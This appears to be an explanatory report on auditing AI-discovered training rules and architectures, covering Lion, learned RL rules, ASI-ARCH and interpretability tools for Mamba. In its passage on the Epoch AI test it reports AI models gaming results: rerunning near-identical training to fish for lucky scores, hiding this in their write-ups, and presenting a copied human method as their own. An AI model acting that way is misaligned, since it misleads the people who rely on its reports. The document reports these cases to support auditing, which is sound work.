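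Auditors can learn things from the evaluator that they can't learn from the code and comments. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A line that looks arbitrary may be there to satisfy one of those constraints. Auditors should therefore ask for the evaluator, including its earlier versions, as well as the winning program.

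### From reading to explaining

An auditor can turn a readable program into an explained one in five steps.

1. Remove every statement that can't affect the output. Software can do this automatically by tracing which statements each output depends on.
2. Ablate the remaining statements one at a time and rerun the evaluation. If the results don't get worse, leave the statement out. Some statements may be backups for each other, so it's worth removing a few in combination as well.
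3. Rewrite what is left in terms that specialists already know, and check that each rewrite gives the same results. Searches often rediscover known methods. Google Research's *AutoML-Zero* describes a search that arrived at gradient descent although nobody had supplied the gradient as a building block.
4. Use the short version to predict what the program will do in cases the search never tried.
5. Test those predictions, especially at larger sizes. If one fails, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

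### Lion, from 21 statements to six

Chen and colleagues took a program through most of these steps. They wanted a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. The search started from 1,000 copies of AdamW, the usual choice. In each round it picked two programs at random, added a mutated copy of the better one and discarded the oldest program in the population. This worked far better than random search, which tried more than two million programs and found none that came close to AdamW.

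The winning program had 21 statements. Automatic tracing found that eight of them had no effect, including one that subtracted a variable from itself. Removing these and regrouping the rest left 12 statements. The table lists what happened to those 12, where g is the current gradient, w is a weight, m is a running average of past gradients and c is a temporary value.

| Evolved program | Final version | Reason for the change |
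|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of g, then take its arcsine | Removed | Results did not get worse |
| c = 0.1g + 0.9m | Kept | |
| Divide c by the square root of c² | sign(c) | The result is always 1 or −1 |
| New m = −0.109g + 1.109c | New m = 0.01g + 0.99m | Roughly equivalent |
| Add 0.4602w | Add λw | Users can set λ |
| Multiply the update by 0.0002 | Multiply by η | Users can set η |
| Take a hyperbolic cosine | Removed | The next training step overwrites it |

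The automatic check missed the hyperbolic cosine because the program returned it as an output. Someone had to follow the program from one training step to the next to see that nothing ever used it.

The result, which they named Lion, takes six statements of code:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Each weight moves by the same amount η, in the direction c gives, and the λw term pulls it slightly towards zero. If the current gradient has the opposite sign to the running average, it reverses the step only when it is more than nine times as large as the average.

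One of these rewrites is only approximate. With the full constants from the evolved program, the new m is about 0.002g + 0.998m, which averages over roughly 560 steps instead of Lion's 100. Lion is therefore similar to the evolved program but not equivalent to it. The difference matters little here because Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Lion itself. But an auditor who simplified a program already in use would have to test the simplified version against the original.

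Ablation confirmed that Lion benefits from having two averages. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a single one, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 80.77% to 79.54% or 79.90%, depending on the averaging constant. Both results were below the 80.12% reached with AdamW.

The evolved constant 0.4602 probably suited only the small tasks used in the search. Chen and colleagues set this constant, λ, to 10 for one image classifier and to 0.01 for a language model with 7.5 billion weights.

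The short formula also lets people predict how Lion will behave. Lion stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so it should need less memory. Training one image classifier took 8 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW. Because every weight moves by the full η, Lion should also need a smaller η than AdamW, and in the experiments it did. Finally, Lion should benefit from averaging each gradient over more examples, since the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong. The best batch size for the same type of classifier was 4,096 examples with Lion and 256 with AdamW.

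It is less clear why Lion sometimes produces better models. One image classifier trained with Lion fitted its training data less closely than the AdamW version but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages overfitting. That is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect. On a very large text dataset, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than models trained with an existing optimiser. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, praises Lion for being compact and interpretable, but warns that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful validation at other sizes.

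### A learned rule reduced to a formula

Lion was a program from the start. Other searches use a neural network as the training rule, so there is no code to simplify. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) turned one of these networks into a formula in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*.

They were trying to improve PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method. After a batch of attempts, PPO estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it was than the agent's usual behaviour. Training then makes actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Because A is only an estimate, large changes are risky. The method therefore maximises the average of

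rA − f(r, A),

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and f is a penalty called the drift function. PPO's penalty cancels any further gain once r has moved a set distance from 1 in the favoured direction.

Lu and colleagues replaced this penalty with a small network, which they trained by evolution strategies on one task, a simulated four-legged robot. They built the network so that f could never be negative, and so that f and its slope were both zero at r = 1. An existing theorem guarantees that any method with such a penalty keeps improving, at least in its idealised form.

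Since f has only two inputs, they could draw its entire behaviour as a heat map. Two patterns stood out. For good actions, the incentive to raise the probability faded gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. For bad actions that had already become much less likely, the rule pushed the probability back up. Lu and colleagues wrote both patterns as a formula:

f = ReLU[(r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)] if A ≥ 0

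f = ReLU[A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6)] if A < 0

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For an action with A = −1, the formula pushes the probability down until r reaches about 0.56, and pushes it up if r falls below that. An agent therefore keeps trying an action that has done worse than expected, but less often.

If this account is right, agents trained with the rule should behave more randomly than agents trained with PPO, and Lu and colleagues found this on the robot task. The formula also performed as well as the network on tasks not used in the search, and both beat PPO on most of them. This is strong evidence that the formula captures what made the network work. The formula leaves out some sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them didn't improve performance, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the spikes are a side effect of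 the network's design. They also warn that the rule may be tuned to details of the PPO code they built on.

### Learned optimisers explained in parts

A rule with a memory is harder to draw. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) studied optimisers that were recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Each received only the gradient of the weight being trained. They trained optimisers on four tasks, the largest being a digit-recognition network with 82,250 weights. On each task, the learned optimiser beat three tuned standard optimisers.

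They first held the internal state fixed and plotted the change in the weight against the gradient. Familiar techniques produce recognisable shapes on this plot. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. If the line flattens at both ends, the optimiser is limiting the effect of very large gradients. A vertical shift means momentum, the tendency to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps.

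Next, they looked for states where the optimiser settles if the gradient stays constant, much as Randall Beer did with evolved walking controllers. Close to such a state, a complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear system, which splits into separate parts v that each follow

v ← βv + αg + constant.

This is the standard momentum equation, where β sets how long past gradients influence the optimiser's updates. In some of the optimisers, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value.

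The same tools also revealed less familiar behaviour. On two tasks, the state drifted along a fixed path even when the gradient was zero, which changed the learning rate over time like a built-in schedule. Large gradients pushed the state into regions where the slope was shallower, which lowered the learning rate. Standard optimisers do something similar by a different mechanism.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand how these mechanisms fit together. They didn't build a short formula to replace the network, so their study has no equivalent of Lu and colleagues' test. Their weakest finding is that the digit-recognition optimiser used different learning rates for different layers. They describe this as a correlation, and the optimiser may have been responding to something else that varies from layer to layer.

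### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule from Google DeepMind, is the strongest of these learned rules and the least explained. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent to match. They trained it on a large population of agents in different games, adjusting the rule so that the agents would earn more reward. The version called Disco103 learned from 103 environments and has 754,778 weights, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a public copy of the rule.

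DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games it hadn't trained on. In most methods, people choose what an agent's predictions mean, such as the reward it expects from an action. DiscoRL is hard to explain partly because some of its agents' predictions were deliberately given no assigned meaning, and the learning rule determines what they represent.

Oh and colleagues partly worked out what these predictions had come to represent. The predictions carry information about the near future, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices will be. But knowing what some of the signals represent falls well short of knowing how the rule uses them, and Oh and colleagues didn't reduce the rule to equations. Lu and colleagues had an easier job because their network had two inputs and filled one gap in an already understood method.

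Without such an account, only testing can establish where DiscoRL works. In *GREMLIN*, the independent researcher Gaspard (2026) used Disco103 to train small agents on six tasks and compared it with DQN, an older method designed by people. Disco103 did better on two tasks and worse on four. On the game Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, compared with 9.18 for DQN and 1.42 for a learning rule that had never been trained. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and learned from far fewer steps, so these results don't contradict DeepMind's. But nobody could have predicted from the rule itself which tasks it would fail on.

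### What a training rule explains about a model

Even a complete explanation of a training rule doesn't explain the models it produces. Lion's formula does, however, limit the weights of every model trained with it. Each step replaces a weight w with (1 − ηλ)w plus or minus η, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If ηλ is at most 1, a weight that starts between −1/λ and 1/λ stays in that range. With λ = 10, the range is −0.1 to 0.1.

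This is true whether a loan model weighs debts against earnings or relies on the price of the applicant's phone. The difference comes from the data and the trained weights, so an auditor has to look for it there. The same applies to a network layout that an AI agent writes as code. When the training rule is itself a network, as in DiscoRL, the auditor may not even have a general guarantee to start from.

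## Explaining an architecture designed by an AI

When an AI agent designs an architecture, it delivers code, usually short enough for an auditor to read in a day. The code does not show why this layout scored better than the others the agent tried, or how a model trained with it will treat a particular applicant. An auditor therefore has to explain the layout, why it works and the trained weights separately.

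The reason needs particular care, because the agent that wrote the code usually wrote the explanation too.

### Lessons from neural architecture search

Researchers automated the choice of architecture long before agents could write code. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) traces the field back to programs that evolved a network's connections along with its weights. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le later used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose layouts for another. The resulting models were competitive with hand-designed ones, but the search required a very large amount of computation. Some later methods reduced this by training a single oversized network that contains every candidate layout, and others by evolving a population of layouts. Both kinds choose from a search space, which is a set of options that people fixed in advance.

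Searched layouts often look strange, but two studies suggest that their good results don't come from the strange parts. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Antoine Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight search methods with layouts picked at random from the same search spaces. Many of the methods struggled to beat the average random layout, and tricks in the training procedure had a larger effect on accuracy. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Xingchen Wan and colleagues, 2022) found that large parts of a searched layout could change with little effect. The parts that mattered followed a few simple patterns, and random layouts that included those patterns matched the best searched ones.

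An auditor should therefore treat an odd detail as incidental until an ablation shows that it matters. This evidence comes mostly from image classifiers built from parts so well chosen that it was hard to pick a bad layout. Agents that write their own code have far more freedom, so their unusual choices could matter more.

Jeong and colleagues combine the two approaches in a system called AgentNAS. A language model designs a network and divides it into as many as 20 named slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. A conventional search then looks for the best combination. On one image task, the search reduced the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. It replaced modules in two later stages of the network and added normalisation and activation steps to the early stages.

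Slots like these make auditing easier. Each inserted step has an alternative that does nothing, so an auditor can switch the steps off one at a time and retrain. But the search can also change the learning rate, so the auditor should hold that fixed before attributing the gain to a step.

### How ASI-ARCH designs a layer

Agents can also work without slots. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system of language-model agents that designs linear attention layers for language models. Linear attention needs less computation than the transformer's standard attention. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a table of fixed size and updates it at each token.

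The starting point was DeltaNet, a layer designed by people. At each token, DeltaNet computes a key k and a value v and updates its table S by

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

Here Sk is what the table currently returns for that key. The update moves it towards v, and β sets how far.

ASI-ARCH divides the work between three roles. The Researcher picks a parent from the ten best designs so far and looks at four others ranked between 11th and 50th. It also receives three relevant entries from a knowledge base that summarises about 100 papers. It then writes code for a new layer and a "motivation", a statement of what it changed and why. Automatic checks reject proposals whose motivation is too close to an earlier one, and catch errors such as giving the model access to the words it is supposed to predict.

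The Engineer trains the new design and, if the run crashes, has a debugging agent edit the code. The Engineer stops runs that train at less than half the baseline's speed. It also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, because such a large improvement probably means the answers have leaked into the input.

The Analyzer compares the design's results with those of its parent and siblings. It writes an account of which changes helped and why, and the Researcher can use it in later rounds.

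The search ranks designs by

fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge],

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The last term comes from a language model that marks each design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as simplicity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. DeltaNet counts as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later version by people, as a 10. A mark of s contributes (s − 1)/9.

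A design that only matches DeltaNet gets 0.5 for each measured term and 0.44 from the judge, for a fitness of 0.48. If the judge raises its mark from 5 to 8, fitness rises by 0.11 even though the design performs no better. The two measured terms together can raise fitness by at most 0.33.

The judge's scores also gained influence as the search went on. After about 900 experiments, further improvements in performance barely raised the values on the S-shaped curves, while the judge's scores kept rising. Xu and colleagues intended this, because they wanted later designs to be more refined and varied. But a winning design may therefore contain parts that raised its score from the language-model judge without improving performance.

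The search narrowed the candidates in three rounds:

| Round | Weights per model | Training tokens | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 beat the existing designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | See the next table |

About three-quarters of the designs passed the first round, so beating DeltaNet at that size was not difficult. The second round was a better test, partly because it used full benchmarks instead of 500 questions from each.

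### How large the improvement is

Xu and colleagues tested the five finalists on 14 accuracy benchmarks. The search had used eight of these throughout, and the other six were new. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
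| FusionGatedFIRNet (best finalist) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (weakest finalist) | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best finalist beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, while Mamba2, the strongest human-designed architecture in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. The claim that ASI-ARCH achieved nearly three times Mamba2's gain is based on these two figures. But 0.97 is the best of five results. The average finalist gained 0.56 points, and the weakest gained 0.07.

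The finalists' average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search but only 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point gain as evidence that the designs had not merely adapted to the search's own tests, but this evidence is weak because it depends on very few answers. One of the six new benchmarks is a reading test with 120 questions, and DeltaNet got 48 of them right. Two more correct answers would have raised DeltaNet's average on the new benchmarks by 0.28 points and removed almost all of the gain.

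The results for the final models include no error bars. Results for the two older designs suggest how unstable such comparisons are. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points at 340 million weights, on a similar set of tests, but lost by 0.58 points at 1.3 billion.

The new designs also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. Given the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text, which might have closed some of the gap. Before asking why FusionGatedFIRNet is better, an auditor should check whether it is still better when both designs get the same resources.

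### Where the ideas came from

To trace the origin of the designs, Xu and colleagues had a language model label each component as coming from the published papers, the Analyzer's accounts of earlier experiments, or the Researcher itself.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The agent's own | 10.1% | 6.6% |

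The best designs relied mainly on familiar components, especially convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, and gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. They rarely used exotic ones, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. An auditor can therefore look up most of the components in the literature, although they may behave in unfamiliar ways when combined.

The labels are less reliable than the percentages make them look. A language model assigned them by reading descriptions, and an idea it called original could have come from a paper in the agent's training data. An idea credited to earlier experiments is only as reliable as the Analyzer's account of them.

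Xu and colleagues also had the system summarise what the 105 designs had in common as design rules, then apply those rules to three other kinds of layer in models with 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. This is a better test of an explanation than the success of the original designs, because the rules had to work on layers that played no part in the search.

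Even so, the weakest layer, GLA, gained the most. The improved GLA scored 47.60, slightly below the unmodified HGRN2 (47.67) and Mamba2 (47.84). The rules may mostly add something that GLA lacked and the other two already had.

### Why a stated reason is a hypothesis

Under ASI-ARCH's instructions, the Researcher must write the code first and "only then" the motivation. Every change also needs a solid theoretical justification, so the Researcher will supply one whether or not a theory guided the design. The novelty check puts further pressure on the motivation because it compares motivations and not code. A proposal whose motivation sounds familiar goes back for revision, while a design similar to an earlier one can pass if its motivation sounds new. Xu and colleagues note that some of the 105 best designs share a name and are very similar.

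The names and comments in the code are not dependable either. Every design must keep the class name "DeltaNet", however much it differs from the original. The agent that checks the code has instructions to ignore comment quality and variable naming. The debugging agent may change the code after the Researcher has finished, and its instructions don't include updating the motivation.

The Analyzer looks for gaps between the motivation and the code, but it usually has only one training run per design, and it is instructed to give the precise mechanism behind each improvement and decline. It will therefore tend to explain differences that are due only to chance, and the Researcher may build on those explanations.

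A system can also record the reason for a design before building it. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, in which one agent writes a research proposal and a second reviews it before a third writes any code. A fourth agent rates how closely the code follows the proposal. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, with up to 350 million weights. A reason recorded before the experiment can still be wrong, but it is more useful to an auditor than one written afterwards because nobody could have fitted it to the result.

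The research organisation Epoch AI found in October 2026 that agents may give a misleading account even when they know better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method reached 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

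Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models explained in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods those mechanisms built on.

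Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better, but their accounts had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra built its entry on a partial copy of that method without saying so. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score.

The test concerned a training method, not an architecture, and involved only a few models. It is still relevant to design documents, because a mechanism can do almost nothing even when its description is detailed and technically correct. The logs and repeated runs revealed this problem, which an auditor would not have discovered from the write-ups.

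### One agent's record over ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent try to improve an unusual image classifier through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. Each experiment changed one thing, and the agent kept the change only if accuracy improved. The agent had to write down its reason before each run and the result afterwards, which is the kind of record an auditor would want.

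Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept was to add a feedforward sublayer, which almost every transformer already has. This accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained. Changes to training settings such as the learning rate added another 2.58 points. Most of the distinctive details in the final design added between 0.1 and 0.8 points each.

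A later experiment in the same series removed the feedforward part and lost only 1.07 points, presumably because other additions had taken over some of its function by then. As with the neurons of an evolved controller, a component's contribution depends on what else is present.

Some findings reversed when the task changed. Removing one form of regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from memorising its training data, raised the score on CIFAR-10 by 0.46 points but lowered it by 0.60 points on a harder dataset with a model about four times as large. Two other training choices that hurt in the first setting helped in the second. The agent did not recheck its earlier conclusions until people prompted it to. Safdar and Saadeldin warn that differences in how they ran the two phases may partly explain the reversals.

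The agent's statements about its plans were also a poor guide to what it did. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another small variation on the current one. The initial instructions suggested repeating experiments with different random seeds, but the agent never proposed this on its own. Without such repeats, nobody can tell whether a 0.12-point gain came from the change or from chance.

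This was one run of one agent, so the percentages won't carry over to other projects. But each change has its own entry, so an outsider can see that most of the details contributed little, which they couldn't have learned from the finished code.

Agents may find it harder to judge results than to produce them. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests that give agents the central question of an unpublished paper, and it lists creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations.

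### How much research AI leads

Developers are handing more of this work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it worked with full autonomy on none of the measured tasks.

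Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. The company's product was therefore rating its own contribution, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

The figure also covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether an AI designed any part of a released model's architecture. An auditor has to ask the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Evaluators with that access could check both the estimate and the history of a particular design.

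### Finding out why a design works

An auditor should begin with the records of the search, especially the final code (after any debugging), the design's parent and siblings, the separate parts of its fitness score, and the number of designs the search tried. If a design was selected mainly because a judge rated it highly, there may be no performance gain to explain.

The comparison should be rerun because the winner of a large search is partly lucky. In ASI-ARCH's first round, each design's score was an average over seven tests of 500 questions each, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all 1,773 designs had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would still have been about 2.7 points above average. Among the best 105 designs, HyenaMAFR had the highest first-round score. It led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at 20 million weights and by 1.28 at 340 million.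 The design that did best at 340 million had led Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points in the first round.

The remedy is to train both the new design and the baseline several times from different random seeds. Suppose the auditor trains each five times and the scores of identical designs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference is then

0.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.32.

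A gain of 0.97 points would almost certainly be real, since it would be about three times the standard error. A gain of 0.29 points would be smaller than the standard error, so the auditor couldn't be confident that there was an improvement to explain.

Xu and colleagues repeated the search in two shorter runs with a different language model. The best scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. This is good evidence that the process reliably finds improvements, but it doesn't show that another search would find the same design, or that FusionGatedFIRNet would keep its lead if it were retrained.

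Repeating runs takes little compute when the models are small. For *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, the testers ran each agent-written solution 200 times. They also found that two older models had gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, which is a much simpler explanation for the gains than a better design.

An auditor can ablate a component in a trained model, or remove it from the architecture and retrain from scratch. Ablation tests whether the trained weights rely on the component, but the model may fail only because it was trained with the component present. Retraining takes more compute, but it is the right test for a claim about the design because it shows whether the architecture needs the component.

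Components that can replace each other need to be tested in combination, and very small effects need many repeated tests. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an agent, run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 of them helped, with a combined improvement of about 11%. The average gain was roughly half a percent per change, which a single ablation run could easily miss.

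An architecture search has already trained many near-copies of the winner, and comparing their scores can suggest which changes helped. For example, if a parent scored 42.1, a child with an added convolution scored 43.0, and another child with the same convolution and a new gate scored 43.2, the convolution is the more likely source of the gain. The gate's 0.2 points could be chance.

Genesys makes it easier to compare a design with its relatives because it stores each design as a tree of units, and a new design usually changes one unit or mixes the units of two parents. In ASI-ARCH, a child may differ from its parent in several ways at once, in which case the auditor can train the missing intermediate versions. Because relatives from the search have usually been trained only once each, they are best used for choosing which ablations to run.

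The auditor should test the stated reason for a design by turning it into a prediction that could fail. FusionGatedFIRNet sends its input through several paths, some for nearby words and one for the long-term table. Many other designs mix such paths with weights that must add up to 1, so strengthening one weakens the rest. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, which, according to Xu and colleagues, lets the local and global paths stay active at the same time.

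If that is why the design works, both gates should often be above 0.5 for the same word, which is impossible when the weights have to add up to 1. An auditor can measure how often this happens. If it is rare, the model isn't using the freedom that supposedly explains its success. If it is common, the auditor can then retrain the design with weights that add up to 1 and see whether the gain disappears.

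The auditor should also test whether the extra paths matter more than the gates. Fixing every gate at its average value and retraining keeps the paths but stops the model from adjusting them to each word. If accuracy holds up, adaptive gating is not the reason for the gain, however convincing the motivation for it sounds.

**An auditor should repeat the main tests at the intended size.** ASI-ARCH chose its designs using models with 20 million weights, and the reversals in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments show that a conclusion that is sound at one size can fail at another. When full-size training is too expensive, the auditor can test at two or three smaller sizes and check whether a component's effect shrinks as the model grows.

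These tests cover only the layout. The auditor still has to examine the trained weights, using tools that developers may never have tried on such a design.

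## Checking which interpretability tools work on a new architecture

Many interpretability tools rely on parts of the transformer that other architectures may lack, so an auditor with an unfamiliar model first has to find out which tools still apply. Experiments on other architectures suggest that most general methods still work, but methods for tracing information from word to word often need rebuilding.

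### What the tools assume

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it. Many interpretability tools need little more than such a stream, while others depend on more of the architecture.

| Assumption | Tools that rely on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Layers share a stream | Logit lens, steering, most probes and sparse autoencoders | Holds in the main recurrent models, but needs checking in a new design |
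| Attention maps show which tokens a layer draws on | Attention plots, cutting the link between two tokens | State-space models have no such maps, and linear attention has only implied ones |
| Each position holds one token's information | Changing the activity at a chosen word | Recurrent models mix earlier tokens into one state |
| Information takes a fixed route | Ablation, copying activity between runs | Gates and routers can change the route |
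| The model writes out its reasoning | Reading that text | Some models reason in hidden states |

Mamba is the best-studied state-space model, a type that reads text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. Each layer has many channels working in parallel. In simplified form, a channel with state h, input x and output y follows

h ← ah + bx, y = ch,

where a, b and c depend on the current input, and a lies between 0 and 1. The input at token j therefore affects the output at a later token t with the weight

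cₜ · aₜ · aₜ₋₁ · … · aⱼ₊₁ · bⱼ.

If every a is 0.5 and b and c are 1, an input from three tokens back has a weight of 0.125. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) derives attention-like maps from Mamba's layers. These maps are harder to use than a transformer's attention maps, because even a Mamba with 130 million parameters has 1,536 channels per layer, and each input x already mixes up to four neighbouring tokens.

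DeltaNet, the linear attention layer that the ASI-ARCH search started from, has a different problem because it partly overwrites its table at each token. If two tokens have the same key (of length 1) and the write strength β is 1, the second completely erases what the first stored. An auditor who ablates the second token's update therefore also restores the first token's value.

Gated paths can confound an experiment in a similar way. Barez and colleagues describe this problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Changing the activity in one layer can cause later layers to route the token to different experts. Suppose such a change lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.50, but only to 0.70 when the auditor keeps the original routing fixed. Rerouting then accounts for two-thirds of the drop. The same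 check, with the gates held fixed, makes sense for FusionGatedFIRNet, the ASI-ARCH design whose gates depend on the input.

### Tools tried on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures. It compared a Mamba model with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either. Steering through the recurrent state also worked, but combining the two kinds of steering added little.

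The second method, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to show which token the model would predict at that point. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers it mostly returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same embedding table for input and output. An auditor who didn't know this might think the early layers were predicting that each token would repeat.

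The third experiment is the closest to an audit. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity, using only easy questions that mentioned "Alice". On hard "Bob" questions, the probes still separated right from wrong answers with a score above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

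Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They used activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another. A model should complete "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and do otherwise if the name is Pelé. They copied one piece of activity from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how far the probability p of "basketball" recovered:

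effect = (p after copying − p for Pelé) / (p for Jordan − p for Pelé).

If these probabilities are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.80, the effect is 0.6. Across 400 facts, the strongest effects in Mamba were at the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern, but one type of transformer component acts mainly at the name's last token in the early and middle layers, and no type of component in Mamba was specialized in this way.

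In tests on 2,000 examples, Sharma and colleagues could also replace facts by making a small change to one table of weights. This worked best on the table that writes each layer's result to the shared stream. Edits to the gate's table failed in some middle layers, even though it seemed the natural target because the gate acts mostly at the person's name. The researchers also couldn't cut the link between just two chosen tokens. They could only block a token's information from reaching all later tokens, so they couldn't isolate what the last token did.

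Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied how a 48-layer Mamba model chooses between names, such as completing "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". They searched for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass information between tokens. Layer 39 was in every set, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 39 also stored each name one position late, so an auditor looking for "Ann" at its own position in the layer's state would miss it. Automatic circuit-finding tools also worked, though they don't show what each part of the circuit does.

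### Whether different designs learn the same features

If two designs learn the same features, an auditor of one can start from what researchers know about the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether Mamba learns the same features as Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models, ran a million tokens through them and found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature.

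The average best correlation between the two architectures was 0.74. As a baseline, Pythia and a copy trained from a different random seed gave 0.76. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons hardly matched.

The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features, which an auditor is more likely to care about, typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the architecture isn't the main cause. Even so, the average overstates the evidence that designs converge on complex concepts.

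Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba continues repeated patterns by the same general method as a transformer's pair of attention heads, but it links each token to the previous one with a convolution. It also stores the result one position late, as in the names task, and they don't know why.

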